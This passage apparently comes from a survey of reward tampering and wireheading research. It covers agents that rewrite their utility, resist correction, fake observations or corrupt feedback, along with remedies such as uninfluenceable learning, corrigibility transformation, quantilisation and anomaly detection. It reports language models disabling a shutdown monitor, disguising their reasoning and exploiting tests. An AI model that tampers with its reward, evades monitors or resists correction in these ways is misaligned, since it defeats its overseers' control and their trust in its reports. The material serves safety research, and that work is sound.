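Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe a chess program that types its moves into a text interface, where a bug lets it type a command that sets its own utility to 1 whatever happens. An agent that values each future moment by the utility function in force at that moment will type the command. With a discount factor γ, a constant utility of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9, which is the most any policy can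 achieve. An agent that values the future by its present utility function leaves the bug alone, because using it would make its later self stop trying to win. That agent may still have an incentive to falsify the board position that its utility function receives, which is input tampering and needs a separate remedy.

The agent's objective changes whenever the settings change. An agent may push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out to make room for a diamond. The designers have to decide whether the agent's plans should take such changes into account, and the two choices produce very different agents.

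Suppose first that the agent foresees its own later change of aim. It knows that whatever settings it has tomorrow will direct what it does tomorrow. The diagram then contains the path

A₁ → θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃,

where the first settings, θ₁, judge the final reward. By influencing the settings, the agent can steer its later self, and it does best by its present standard if the settings stay as they are. On the grid, it works out what would follow if it walked over the user's tile. Its corrected self would bring in the diamond, which the present settings value at −1. If it walks round the user instead, it can bring in both rocks and get 2. So it walks round. The intended reward is −2, which is worse than the standard agent's.

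The other version plans as if it will keep pursuing its present aim even if the settings change. In its plan, later settings do not affect the reward, so it has no reason to alter or protect them. It sets out to gather rocks and takes the direct route because that brings reward sooner. When it reaches the user's tile, the settings change, its aim changes with them, and it brings in the diamond. The observed and intended rewards are both 1.

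| Agent | What it does | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Flips the diamond setting and gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Foresees its later change of aim | Avoids the user and gathers the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Ignores its later change of aim | Walks over the user's tile and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The good result in the last row depends partly on the layout. The agent didn't look for a correction, and the user happened to be in its way. If the user had been in a far corner, this agent would have gathered the rocks too.

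### Protection against correction

The agent that foresees its later aims looks much better if its initial reward settings are right. Suppose the grid starts with +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and the rock tile is on the shortest path to the diamond. This agent walks around the tile, because flipping the reward for rocks would make its later self collect them, and it ends with observed and intended rewards of 1 each. The agent that ignores later changes walks over the tile, because the flip doesn't affect its plan. Its settings then reward rocks too, so it collects everything and ends with an observed reward of 3 and an intended reward of −1. This is the same result as the standard agent's, even though this agent had no motive to tamper.

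So the choice depends on which error the designers fear more, a wrong reward function they can't correct or a right one that the agent damages by accident. For the systems people build now, the first seems more serious, because designers rarely get a reward function right on the first attempt. They can also protect the settings from accidents with ordinary engineering, whereas an agent that has a motive to avoid correction will work against its user.

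The 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues favoured the other design, an agent that foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function. It proved that such an agent will make only harmless changes. An agent that ignores those effects is indifferent between changing itself and staying as it is, so it may damage itself. But the paper measured performance by the initial utility function, which it assumed captured what people wanted, whereas the 2021 grid starts with a function that doesn't. The 2016 paper did list resistance to correction among its preferred agent's problems, along with a tendency to give up exploring or learning new values when doing so lowers its expected utility.

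Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates the value of an action as if the agent will take the best action next, whatever it really does. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes to the agent's aim. SARSA, a closely related algorithm, learns from the action the agent actually takes next, and some variants of it may naturally take such changes into account.

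### The arrows that must be missing

Both versions of the remedy require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The diagrams represent this assumption by leaving out arrows for any other effect. The assumption fails if other agents can read the reward function. An agent might then rewrite its reward function to convince a partner that it is inclined to cooperate, and it would benefit from the change even as judged by its current reward function.

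The reward function must also reveal nothing about how the world works. If a user's corrections reveal something useful about the world, an agent that foresees its later actions might interfere with the settings just to see how the user reacts. The agent that ignores later changes doesn't need this assumption, because its plans never include looking at later settings.

Finally, the reward function has to be state-based, meaning it may score the state of the grid but not the settings themselves. Designers would break this condition if they tried to discourage tampering by deducting a point whenever the settings change. Reward under the current function would then depend on whether a different function replaces it, and even the agent that ignores its later aims would gain by keeping away from the user.

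These assumptions hold only partly in many real systems. A company's staff can read its agent's reward code, and their corrections do carry information. Everitt and colleagues leave designers to judge, case by case, how far each assumption fails and how much that matters.

A diagram also describes only the objective, so it can't show that a trained agent tampers out of habit or has come to pursue a different goal.

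### Learning a reward without steering it

An agent that judges by its current reward function either resists corrections or fails to plan for them. An agent that treats the right reward function as a fact to discover could welcome corrections, provided it can't influence what it discovers. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a learning process uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts about the environment. In their example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what was written. If it is told to maximise whatever reward is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the contents itself. It loses that influence if the instructions refer to what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope,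 but it learns nothing from that note about what would otherwise have been there.

They also trained simple agents on a grid that represents a child choosing a career. Money lies one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and reaching the stethoscope gives 1 if medicine is. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The first parent the agent asks determines which career counts as right, and until then the agent uses the average of the two reward functions. The experimenters took the mother's answer as the truth.

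When both parents will say "doctor", the agent gives itself a higher score if it never asks. It goes straight to the money and credits itself with 4.9, which is half of 10, minus 0.1 for one move. Its true score is −0.1. An agent with an uninfluenceable version of the process already knows what the mother would say, so it fetches the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

When the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the first agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, then back to the money, and scores 9.5. It would have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money. The detour is wasteful under either career, but the agent takes it because it can't make banking the official career without the mother's answer.

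A weaker condition, which Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable, requires only that the agent can't shift the expected result of the learning. This isn't enough to remove the agent's motive to change its reward function. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and before the toss the agent can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins. The chance that its reward depends on a white win is one half whether or not it makes this choice, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the choice, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

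Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. In direct learning, the agent maximises the expected sum of R(Sₜ; θ*), although it never observes θ*. It starts with a probability for each possible θ* and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(θ* | data) is proportional to P(θ*) × P(data | θ*).

The data are the user's corrections, choices or instructions. The agent can't change θ*, so its only reason to influence the data is to learn more from them. This conclusion depends on the earlier assumptions, adapted to the data.

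On the grid, suppose the agent gives equal odds to "diamonds +1, rocks −1" and to the reverse. If it plans with the average of the two, every object is worth 0 and it has no reason to ask the user. A proper direct learner takes into account what it will learn. After asking, it can earn 1 per step if diamonds are right and 2 if rocks are, so visiting the user is worth an average of 1.5 per step and it goes there at once. A programmer can easily get this wrong by scoring simulated futures with the agent's best guess so far, which produces an agent that ignores later change and won't seek out the user.

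The second method uses a counterfactual. The designers specify a safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent predicts what the reward settings would have become under that policy, and maximises the reward those settings assign to what actually happens. On the grid, it predicts that the user would have set diamonds to +1, so it gathers the diamond. The agent can still avoid or manipulate the real user, but doing so doesn't change what she would have done under the safe policy.

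### When a learner stops listening

Direct learning is very sensitive to the starting probabilities and to the assumed link between the data and θ*. The agent never observes its intended reward, so it can't check that link by experience, and the designers have to supply it. Suppose an agent begins 99% sure that its user wants rocks, and its designers have told it that any correction is right with probability 0.8. When the user corrects it to diamonds, the odds in favour of diamonds rise from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of about 4%, so the agent keeps gathering rocks. It needs four corrections before it changes course, even if it treats each one as independent evidence. If it had started at even odds, one correction would have been enough.

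An agent can be right to ignore a user's correction if the user is mistaken or someone has forged the message. But the agent uses a model of the user to decide which corrections to believe, and the model that leads it to ignore a correction may itself need correcting.

The counterfactual agent doesn't need this assumed link if it can learn how its user makes corrections and if she would make them in the same way under the safe policy. However, it may disregard corrections that respond to what it has actually done. This is a serious drawback, because those are often the corrections people most want it to accept. Suppose a robot breaks a vase and its owner then adds a penalty for broken vases. If the robot had followed a safe policy of standing still, no vase would have broken and she might never have thought of the penalty, so the robot may disregard it.

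Both designs leave the agent with a motive to get information. This is usually welcome, because an agent unsure of its task ought to ask. But the diagrams don't limit how it asks, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. An uninfluenceable process allows this because the agent only finds out faster what the user wants, without changing it.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". One proposal combines the designs by having the agent learn the intended reward directly but ignore possible changes to the learning process itself. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns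 a fixed reward function, and the agent has no motive to prevent this.

### From principle to algorithm

The remedies above assume an agent that can simulate the future and compute the reward for any state it imagines. Many learning algorithms do neither. They receive one number per step and reinforce the actions that preceded it. In the post accompanying the first version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues tested a simple workaround on a grid where the agent can push a word to change which objects earn reward. They trained one value function to predict the number of rocks in the goal area and another to predict the number of diamonds, and the current reward setting determined which one the agent maximised. A standard agent soon learned to push the word and collected more observed reward, while the modified agent left the word alone and collected more diamonds. The method works here because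 the reward can only be one of two known counts. A reward function with thousands of possible settings would need a more general approach.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, offer one. Their method treats each new experience as a proposed change to the agent. Before storing it, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the experience and one without. It then estimates how well each copy would do, using the current agent's learned reward model for the first n steps and its value function for everything after that:

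score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ.

Here each r is a reward the model predicts and Q is the estimated value of what follows. The agent stores the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other copy. If every score is within ε of the true intended value, the gate rejects any experience that would lower that value by more than 2ε, because the errors in the two scores can offset a loss of at most 2ε.

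In one test, a switch on the rocks-and-diamonds grid raised the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. An ordinary learner used the switch, while the gated learner kept gathering diamonds. Opryshko and colleagues also tested three other gridworlds and three simulated robots with planted bonuses, such as a hidden button worth 50 points. On all seven tasks, the gated learner did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

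These results depend on the agent first getting experience without any hacks, so that its reward model learns what normal progress looks like. The gridworld agents got this experience from a version without the exploit, and the robots got it from random movement that rarely triggered the bonus. The gate had no effect without this stage. The stage also accounted for much of the benefit, since an agent that froze its initial reward model and used no gate matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The gate helped where the initial model was wrong. Most tests also let the program score its copies in the real simulator, which a physical robot cannot do, although a learned simulator worked on one small grid. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

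The gate also inherits the drawback of judging by current values. If the reward model has already learned to assign high reward to hitting targets in a lagoon, the gate will let the boat keep circling. It may also reject a genuine correction, because learning from it would lower the score by the old standard. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated start can entrench bad preferences.

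Hudson (2025) starts from this problem in *Corrigibility Transformation* and converts almost any goal into one that accepts correction. In the paper's example, an agent must cross a tile where it may receive a request to shut down, and a button off the direct route disables such requests. The agent takes the detour to the button if the designers forbid it to refuse a request, and it tries to trigger requests if they reward it for accepting them.

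Hudson's method first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so it never needs the button. The method then rewards each action with the value it would have had if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus δ if the agent accepts them. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 when the agent refuses updates, 5 when it accepts them and risks a shutdown, and 8 with the detour. An agent that can't refuse takes the detour, because 8 is more than 5. Under Hudson's method, the reward for the direct route is 10 with refusal and 10 + δ with acceptance, while the reward for the detour is at most 8 + δ. The agent therefore takes the direct route and accepts a shutdown if one comes.

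The agent receives this reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, and it optimizes only for the next reward. Changing its goal or reward function therefore comes too late to affect that reward. Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives no motive for such changes, even if the agent has come to value the reward itself, as long as the original goal doesn't place value on what the agent's goals are. In practice, a learned model has to predict each action's value, and training it on false rewards will make its predictions false too. Using the disabling button must also have some downside for the agent, because the method doesn't discourage a way of blocking updates that has none.

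Hudson also tested the idea on three language models without training them, by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models faced coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected such a plan. When instructed to pass the tests and told that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of cases. With the transformed goal they did so in 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost none. They still exploited the tests in 92% of cases.

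## Theory: reward designs for faked observations and corrupted feedback

An agent with no motive to rewrite its reward function may still feed that function false information. The chess program, for example, could falsify the board position. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies the extreme case, an agent that can rewrite everything it observes.

### The delusion box

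Ring and Orseau put a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. At each step the box applies a program d to whatever the world sends, and the agent receives the result:

observation = d(output of the world).

The agent chooses d as part of its action, and d initially changes nothing. Ring and Orseau ask what four idealised agents would do with the box. All four plan as well as their beliefs allow, but they value different things.

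The reinforcement learning agent values the reward that arrives with each observation, so it programs the box to send the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most

P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1,

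which generously assumes that a world without a box pays the maximum every time. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). With r̄ at 0.6 the threshold is about 0.71, and the agent can get there by exploring.

The goal-seeking agent scores only once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the score. It therefore uses the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If faking success takes one step and reaching the goal takes eight, the agent uses the box when P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128.

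The prediction-seeking agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It keeps mispredicting some observations from the world, but the box can send a sequence that the agent knows in advance, so this agent uses the box too.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It learns nothing from observations it wrote itself, so it has no lasting use for the delusion box. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. That conclusion is hard to accept, because the agent avoids the box only by having no task, and would fetch a diamond, for example, only if doing so were informative.

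When the reinforcement learning agent fakes its observations, it replaces only the reward and still sees everything else, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their view of the world. This difference matters in a version where the environment can alter the agent's code. The faked reward lasts only as long as the program that fakes it, so in a simplified case the reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact. The prediction-seeking agent faces a dilemma, because it can watch for threats only by letting in observations that it may fail to predict. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them.

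### Four pictures of a diamond

In 2021 Everitt and colleagues put a weaker version of the box on the grid of rocks and diamonds. They write the observation at step t as O(Sₜ; φₜ), where φₜ describes how the features of the world that matter for the task show up in the observation. The agent can affect φ, which adds a path to the causal influence diagram:

A₁ → φ₂ → O₂ → R₂.

Input tampering then means pushing φ outside its intended range.

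The agent and the reward function share one camera, which shows only the four tiles to the agent's upper right. The reward is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. One tile on the grid adds a fake diamond to the view each time the agent visits it, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes work like small pictures taped to parts of the lens, so they follow the agent. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear.

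The grid has one real diamond, so an honest agent earns at most 1 per step. An agent that covers all four tiles with fake diamonds and then goes to the goal area earns 4 per step, although the intended reward is 0. Delivering the real diamond takes only two steps, one up and one right, while faking takes more walking. Suppose the honest agent earns reward from step 3 onwards and the faking agent from step 14. The honest agent then earns more in a 16-step episode (14 versus 12), but the faking agent earns more in a 20-step episode (28 versus 18).

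An agent that shares a camera with the reward function has less motive to tamper, because the pictures also block its own view. If it still has to find its way or avoid obstacles, it loses reward by blinding itself. This deterrent is weak on this grid, where the agent has nothing left to do once it faces the goal area. The motive is stronger if the reward function has its own camera, because the agent can cover that one and still see. Designers might still want a separate camera that the agent can't reach, but then they are relying on the barrier to prevent tampering.

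### Rewards that depend on the whole history

The fakes work on this grid because the reward function takes only the latest observation as input. A function that also takes every earlier observation and action can base the reward on how the agent came to have four diamonds in view.

Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The history reveals whether the agent has followed that policy so far, so the function can reward the agent until it deviates. On the grid, the function would reward only an agent that steps up, steps right and then stays put.

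But designers who could write such a function would already know the policy and could program it into the agent. They need a function that recognises success however the agent achieves it, and leaves the agent to search for good methods. On the grid, they could stop counting diamonds once the agent has visited the tile that makes fakes, but in the wider world they would have to foresee every way of making fakes. The condition that a reliable policy exists can also fail, because in an unpredictable or unfamiliar world no policy can do the task reliably if its observations contain too little information about that world.

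History-based rewards don't protect the reward function itself. Once the agent has replaced that function, the original no longer determines the agent's reward, so designers would need to combine history-based rewards with one of the remedies for reward function tampering.

### Rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs

The three agents that use the delusion box all value something in their observations. Hibbard's proposal in *Model-based Utility Functions* is to have the agent value the state of the world as its own model represents it. The agent first learns a model q of its environment. It then scores a history h of observations and actions by averaging over the hidden states z that the model considers possible:

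u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q) × u(h, z).

In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can observe a switch that keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a random one. At each step the agent guesses the next setting and scores 1 if it is right. An agent that watches the switch is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, an average of 0.875. The agent can also overwrite its own observation with any value. But the score depends on the switch itself, and an agent that overwrites its observation loses track of the switch. Its average would drop to 0.5, so it doesn't alter its observation.

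The agent needs to know the state of the world to score well, which gives it a reason to keep its sensors accurate. In a fully predictable world, that reason disappears once the agent has learned the rules, because it no longer needs observations and loses nothing by faking them. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but no general theorem. The designers must also describe what they value, for example "John Smith is healthy", before the agent has learned its model, and the description has to match something in that model.

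In a later note, Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model but points out that an agent with an inaccurate one has simpler problems. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while drying its hair. His reply covers gross errors, but a model can also be accurate and impossible for its designers to interpret.

Everitt and colleagues therefore argue that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can earn reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. Suppose a model stores 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that takes such changes into account may try to prevent its model from being retrained. An agent that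 plans as if its current model will stay in use has no incentive to prevent retraining, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

The beliefs must also contain the relevant fact. A model that learns by predicting observations needs to track the real diamond only if some possible future observation depends on it. The grid meets this condition because a fifth fake clears the view, and the model has to represent what is behind the pictures to predict what the agent will see then. If the pictures were permanent and covered everything, the model could predict perfectly without representing the real diamond.

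Reading a neural network's beliefs is hard. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes a remedy that requires only probabilities from the agent. The agent uses rewards to learn which of several possible reward functions is the intended one. It keeps two probabilities for each reward r in a state s. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe r there, and C(r | s) is the probability, according to its current hypotheses, that r is the intended reward there. The two should agree while the sensors work.

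Suppose a chess program can earn 1, 0 or −1, has no idea which positions are wins, and considers rigging its sensor to report 1. It predicts an observed reward of 1 with certainty, so B is 1, but C is only one third. The agent may take only actions for which B and C agree in every state that might result, so it can't rig the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this rule, the value of an action depends only on the states it leads to and the agent's current hypotheses about the intended reward, not on the rewards the agent expects to observe.

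Everitt and Hutter compare the rule to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change how likely you think it is that there is milk inside, though seeing milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door breaks the rule. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires designers to supply starting hypotheses for which B and C agree whenever the sensors work, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably.

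### Asking about the shower from the kitchen

These designs are all meant to remove the agent's motive to tamper. But an agent with the right motive can still fail if its evidence is bad. In the corrupt reward model, for example, an agent that treats rewards as evidence settles in a state where the reward is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 that this agent can succeed with decoupled feedback, which lets it learn about one state while it is in another.

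In their definition, an agent in state s receives the name of a randomly chosen state s′ and a report of the reward in s′. The report may be blank if s′ can't be assessed from s. A corrupt state can distort any report the agent receives there, but not those received elsewhere.

Suppose there are two states, each with an intended reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary agent reads 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The intended rewards could be (0, 1) if neither state is corrupt, (0, 0) if state 2 is corrupt, or (1, 1) if state 1 is corrupt. An agent with decoupled feedback receives reports about both states in each state. If it gets (0, 1) both times, the intended rewards must be (0, 1), because any other values would require both states to be corrupt.

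More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's intended reward by observing it either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With q = 3, seven states are enough, because at most three of their reports are wrong, so the majority is correct. If the agent can learn every state's intended reward this way and can always get from any state to any other, it learns them all in a finite expected time. The regret per step of the agent that treats rewards as evidence then falls to zero in the long run.

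The proof gives a finite but very large limit on the learning time of 4D × A²ᴰ × N³ steps, where N is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. For ten states, four actions and D = 5, the limit is about 21 billion steps. A sensible method would probably need far fewer, since the proof relies on the agent moving at random.

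Some sources of feedback fit the theorem's conditions better than others. The house robot can ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is good, or return to a lab where its makers have checked the sensors and ask for a careful assessment. Everitt and colleagues also suggest stories, because an agent can hear them almost anywhere and they can describe almost any situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning satisfies the theorem's conditions only if no state is corrupt.

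Decoupled feedback fails when the error in the feedback doesn't depend on where the agent is. If the robot's owner wrongly believes that standing in the shower is useful, she will say so whichever room the robot is in, so taking the majority of her reports won't correct the error. The assumption that at most q states are corrupt fits faulty sensors much better than biased people.

### Learning from what people do

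Another popular proposed solution was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and an agent act in the same world and both try to maximise the person's reward function. Only the person knows this function, so the agent infers it from what the person does. Some researchers argued that such an agent can't have the problem, because it uses its observations only as evidence and has no incentive to corrupt them.

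Everitt and colleagues give a counterexample with two states. The person prefers state 1. The agent can move to either state at will or let the person act. When the person acts in state 2, they end up in state 1 half the time, but a sensor fault makes the agent misread whatever the person does as an attempt to stay in state 2.

Two explanations fit these observations.

| Explanation | Person prefers | Sensor in state 2 | Why they leave half the time |
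|---|---|---|---|
| True | State 1 | Faulty | Attempts to leave succeed half the time |
| False | State 2 | Working | Attempts to stay fail half the time |

Both explanations predict exactly the same data, so the agent can't tell them apart by watching for longer. An agent that thinks faults are rarer than working sensors will choose the false explanation. It then stays in state 2 for good, which is the worst it can do. Nothing it sees in state 1 corrects the error, because the person's actions there don't affect whether they move to state 2. All the evidence about which state is better comes from state 2, which is corrupt, so the condition for decoupled feedback fails.

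This agent did not intend to deceive itself, so the argument about its motives was irrelevant. The example is more contrived than the shower example, and Everitt and colleagues accept that these agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learners. However, Everitt and Hutter argue that a straightforward inverse reinforcement learner may have a motive to alter its own observations, so that the evidence points to a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

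### Choosing at random among the good options

Quantilisation limits how hard the agent pursues the reward it observes. It needs no extra data, which is useful because rich feedback is often unavailable. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for software agents with imperfect goals. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

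In the version by Everitt and colleagues, the agent first visits every state. It then picks at random among the states with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. They assume that at most q of the N states are corrupt and that good states are plentiful, so that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states qualify. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most q/((1 − δ)N). Any other choice gives an intended reward of at least δ. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which gives

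regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

Suppose two states in 2,000 are corrupt. The threshold is about 0.968 and at least 64 states pass it, so the chance of landing in a corrupt one is at most about 3%. The regret is at most 0.06 per step. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises can lose almost 1 per step. But the guarantee weakens quickly as corruption spreads. If 10% of the states are corrupt, the limit on regret rises to 0.53.

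Random choice helps because a maximiser prefers corrupt states with inflated rewards, as in the shower and lagoon examples. If corrupt states were scattered at random, a maximiser would rarely end up in one, so random choice would be pointless.

How an agent randomises affects how often it ends up in a corrupt state. Suppose one action leads to an honest state with a reward of 0.99 and ninety-nine actions lead to the same corrupt state, which displays a reward of 1. A maximiser that occasionally takes a random action will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state, because almost every action leads there. A quantiliser chooses randomly between the two states, so it picks the honest one half the time.

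Real agents can rarely stay in one good state, so they must choose among policies. Everitt and colleagues warn that many high-scoring policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state, in which case choosing randomly among them doesn't help. Their general version therefore picks policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. They call it impractical because the agent would have to estimate the value of every policy.

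Quantilisation also does badly on the grid with fake diamonds. Real work never shows more than one diamond, but fakes can show four. If the designers scale the rewards from 0 to 1, honest work scores at most 0.25, so any threshold above that leaves only fakes to choose from. Quantilisation beats maximising when good outcomes are common and faked ones are rare, but not when the best honest result scores well below a fake.

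A related method for language models modifies best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a reward model, trained to score answers, picks the highest-scoring one. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses a version that adds noise to the choice, originally to protect the privacy of the people whose data trained the reward model. If the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σᵣ, the error in favour of the chosen answer grows without limit as n increases under ordinary best-of-n. With noise, it levels off at σᵣ²/σ, where σ sets the amount of noise. The noise also weakens the choice. When σ equals σᵣ, the chosen answer scores at least as high as a single ordinary answer at most about 76% of the time, compared with almost always for ordinary best-of-n.

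### Telling mechanisms apart inside a predictor

Belief-based rewards only work if someone can interpret the beliefs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, has looked for a way to tell a real outcome from a faked one without fully translating what a model knows. Paul Christiano describes the plan in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), where "ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge.

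In the example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a machine-learning model predicts very well what they will show. The model may predict a diamond on camera because the diamond will still be there, or because somebody will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The predicted images are the same in both cases, and the diamond's owner wants to know which case it is.

ARC's plan has two steps. The first is to find an explanation, called the "normal reason", of why the model's internal computation predicts a diamond in a set of situations where nobody tampered. In the second, a program checks whether the normal reason still accounts for the prediction in a new situation, and raises an alarm if it doesn't.

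Suppose the normal reason is that the cameras catch light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. A robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The image stays the same only because the robber built the fake to match, so the normal reason no longer applies. ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom copy would raise the alarm. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, but here a very large disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

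If this worked fully, designers could let an agent search over plans and discard any plan whose good-looking result came about abnormally, without having to list the possible tricks in advance. ARC hopes the same check would catch a model that behaves well in training for strategic reasons and later acts against its users, since a different mechanism would then produce its answers.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes tests of the idea on language models trained to answer accurately when a prompt begins with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it begins with "Bob:". A detector has to notice when the model switches to Bob's way of answering, without labelled examples of that behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) concludes that such techniques may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better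 ways to evaluate them.

An alarm for abnormal mechanisms can also flag good ones. Vaniver, a reader of Christiano's 2022 post, objected that people often want an AI system to succeed for unusual reasons, such as finding a new cure for cancer. A guard that protects the diamond by a method absent from the training examples might also raise the alarm. People could check rare alarms by hand, but the plan is much less useful if every new idea triggers one.

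ARC also has no finished definition of an "explanation", and expects explanations to be hard to find in a large model. The deepest difficulty is that two different mechanisms may be impossible to tell apart efficiently. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers, which takes a random number a below n and checks whether dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes. Nearly all other numbers fail for most choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass every time. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

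Primes and Carmichael numbers pass the test for different reasons, and the test does not show which reason applies. Suppose somebody uses it to search for a large prime with an extra property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers. The search may well return a Carmichael number. In the same way, a search for plans that result in the cameras showing a diamond may return a plan to tamper with the cameras, and the predictor may contain nothing that distinguishes this plan from one that keeps the diamond in place.

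Efficient tests can separate primes from Carmichael numbers, but mathematicians had the Fermat test for centuries before they found them. ARC knows of no clearly different mechanisms that efficient tests cannot tell apart. Christiano still gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim would apply to every possible computation, so failing to find counterexamples is weak evidence for it.

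If the claim is false, other approaches may fail too, because neither training a model to answer questions honestly nor studying its internal workings can reveal tampering that no efficient procedure can recognise. ARC suggests looking for another property of tampering, such as that a model capable of it must in some sense know what it is doing. Another fallback is to add sensors and secure them until faking a result is harder than achieving it. This needs no theory of mechanisms, but it leaves the incentive to tamper in place.

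## Gridworld experiments on agents whose signal can be faked

An agent that would gain from tampering still has to learn how to do it. Small grids are a good place to watch for this because experimenters can calculate in advance how much reward each kind of behaviour would get. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of grids built at DeepMind that later experimenters have reused.

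### One number for the agent, another for the experimenters

Each grid is at most 10 squares by 10. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Several grids have a goal square that gives 50 points and ends the episode. Each step usually subtracts 1 point, so the agent scores higher if it reaches the goal sooner.

The agent learns from the observed reward, while the program records a performance score hidden from the agent. Leike and colleagues call the task a robustness problem if the reward and the score are identical, and a specification problem if they differ. Coping with a layout that has changed since training is a robustness problem. The agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems because this earns reward, but a faulty reward function gives it no incentive to correct the fault.

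In the tomato watering grid, the agent waters a plant by walking onto its square, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The observed reward counts the plants that look watered, while the performance score counts the plants that really are. On one square, a bucket covers the agent's head and makes every plant look watered, so the agent earns the maximum reward for as long as it stays there. An agent that only waters plants earns less, because they keep drying out. With ten plants, for example, one would dry out about every three steps.

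Tomato watering is an example of input tampering, like the photograph of the diamond, although Leike and colleagues class it as reward gaming. No other grid in their 2017 set tests tampering, but DeepMind added one, a rocks-and-diamonds grid, in 2019.

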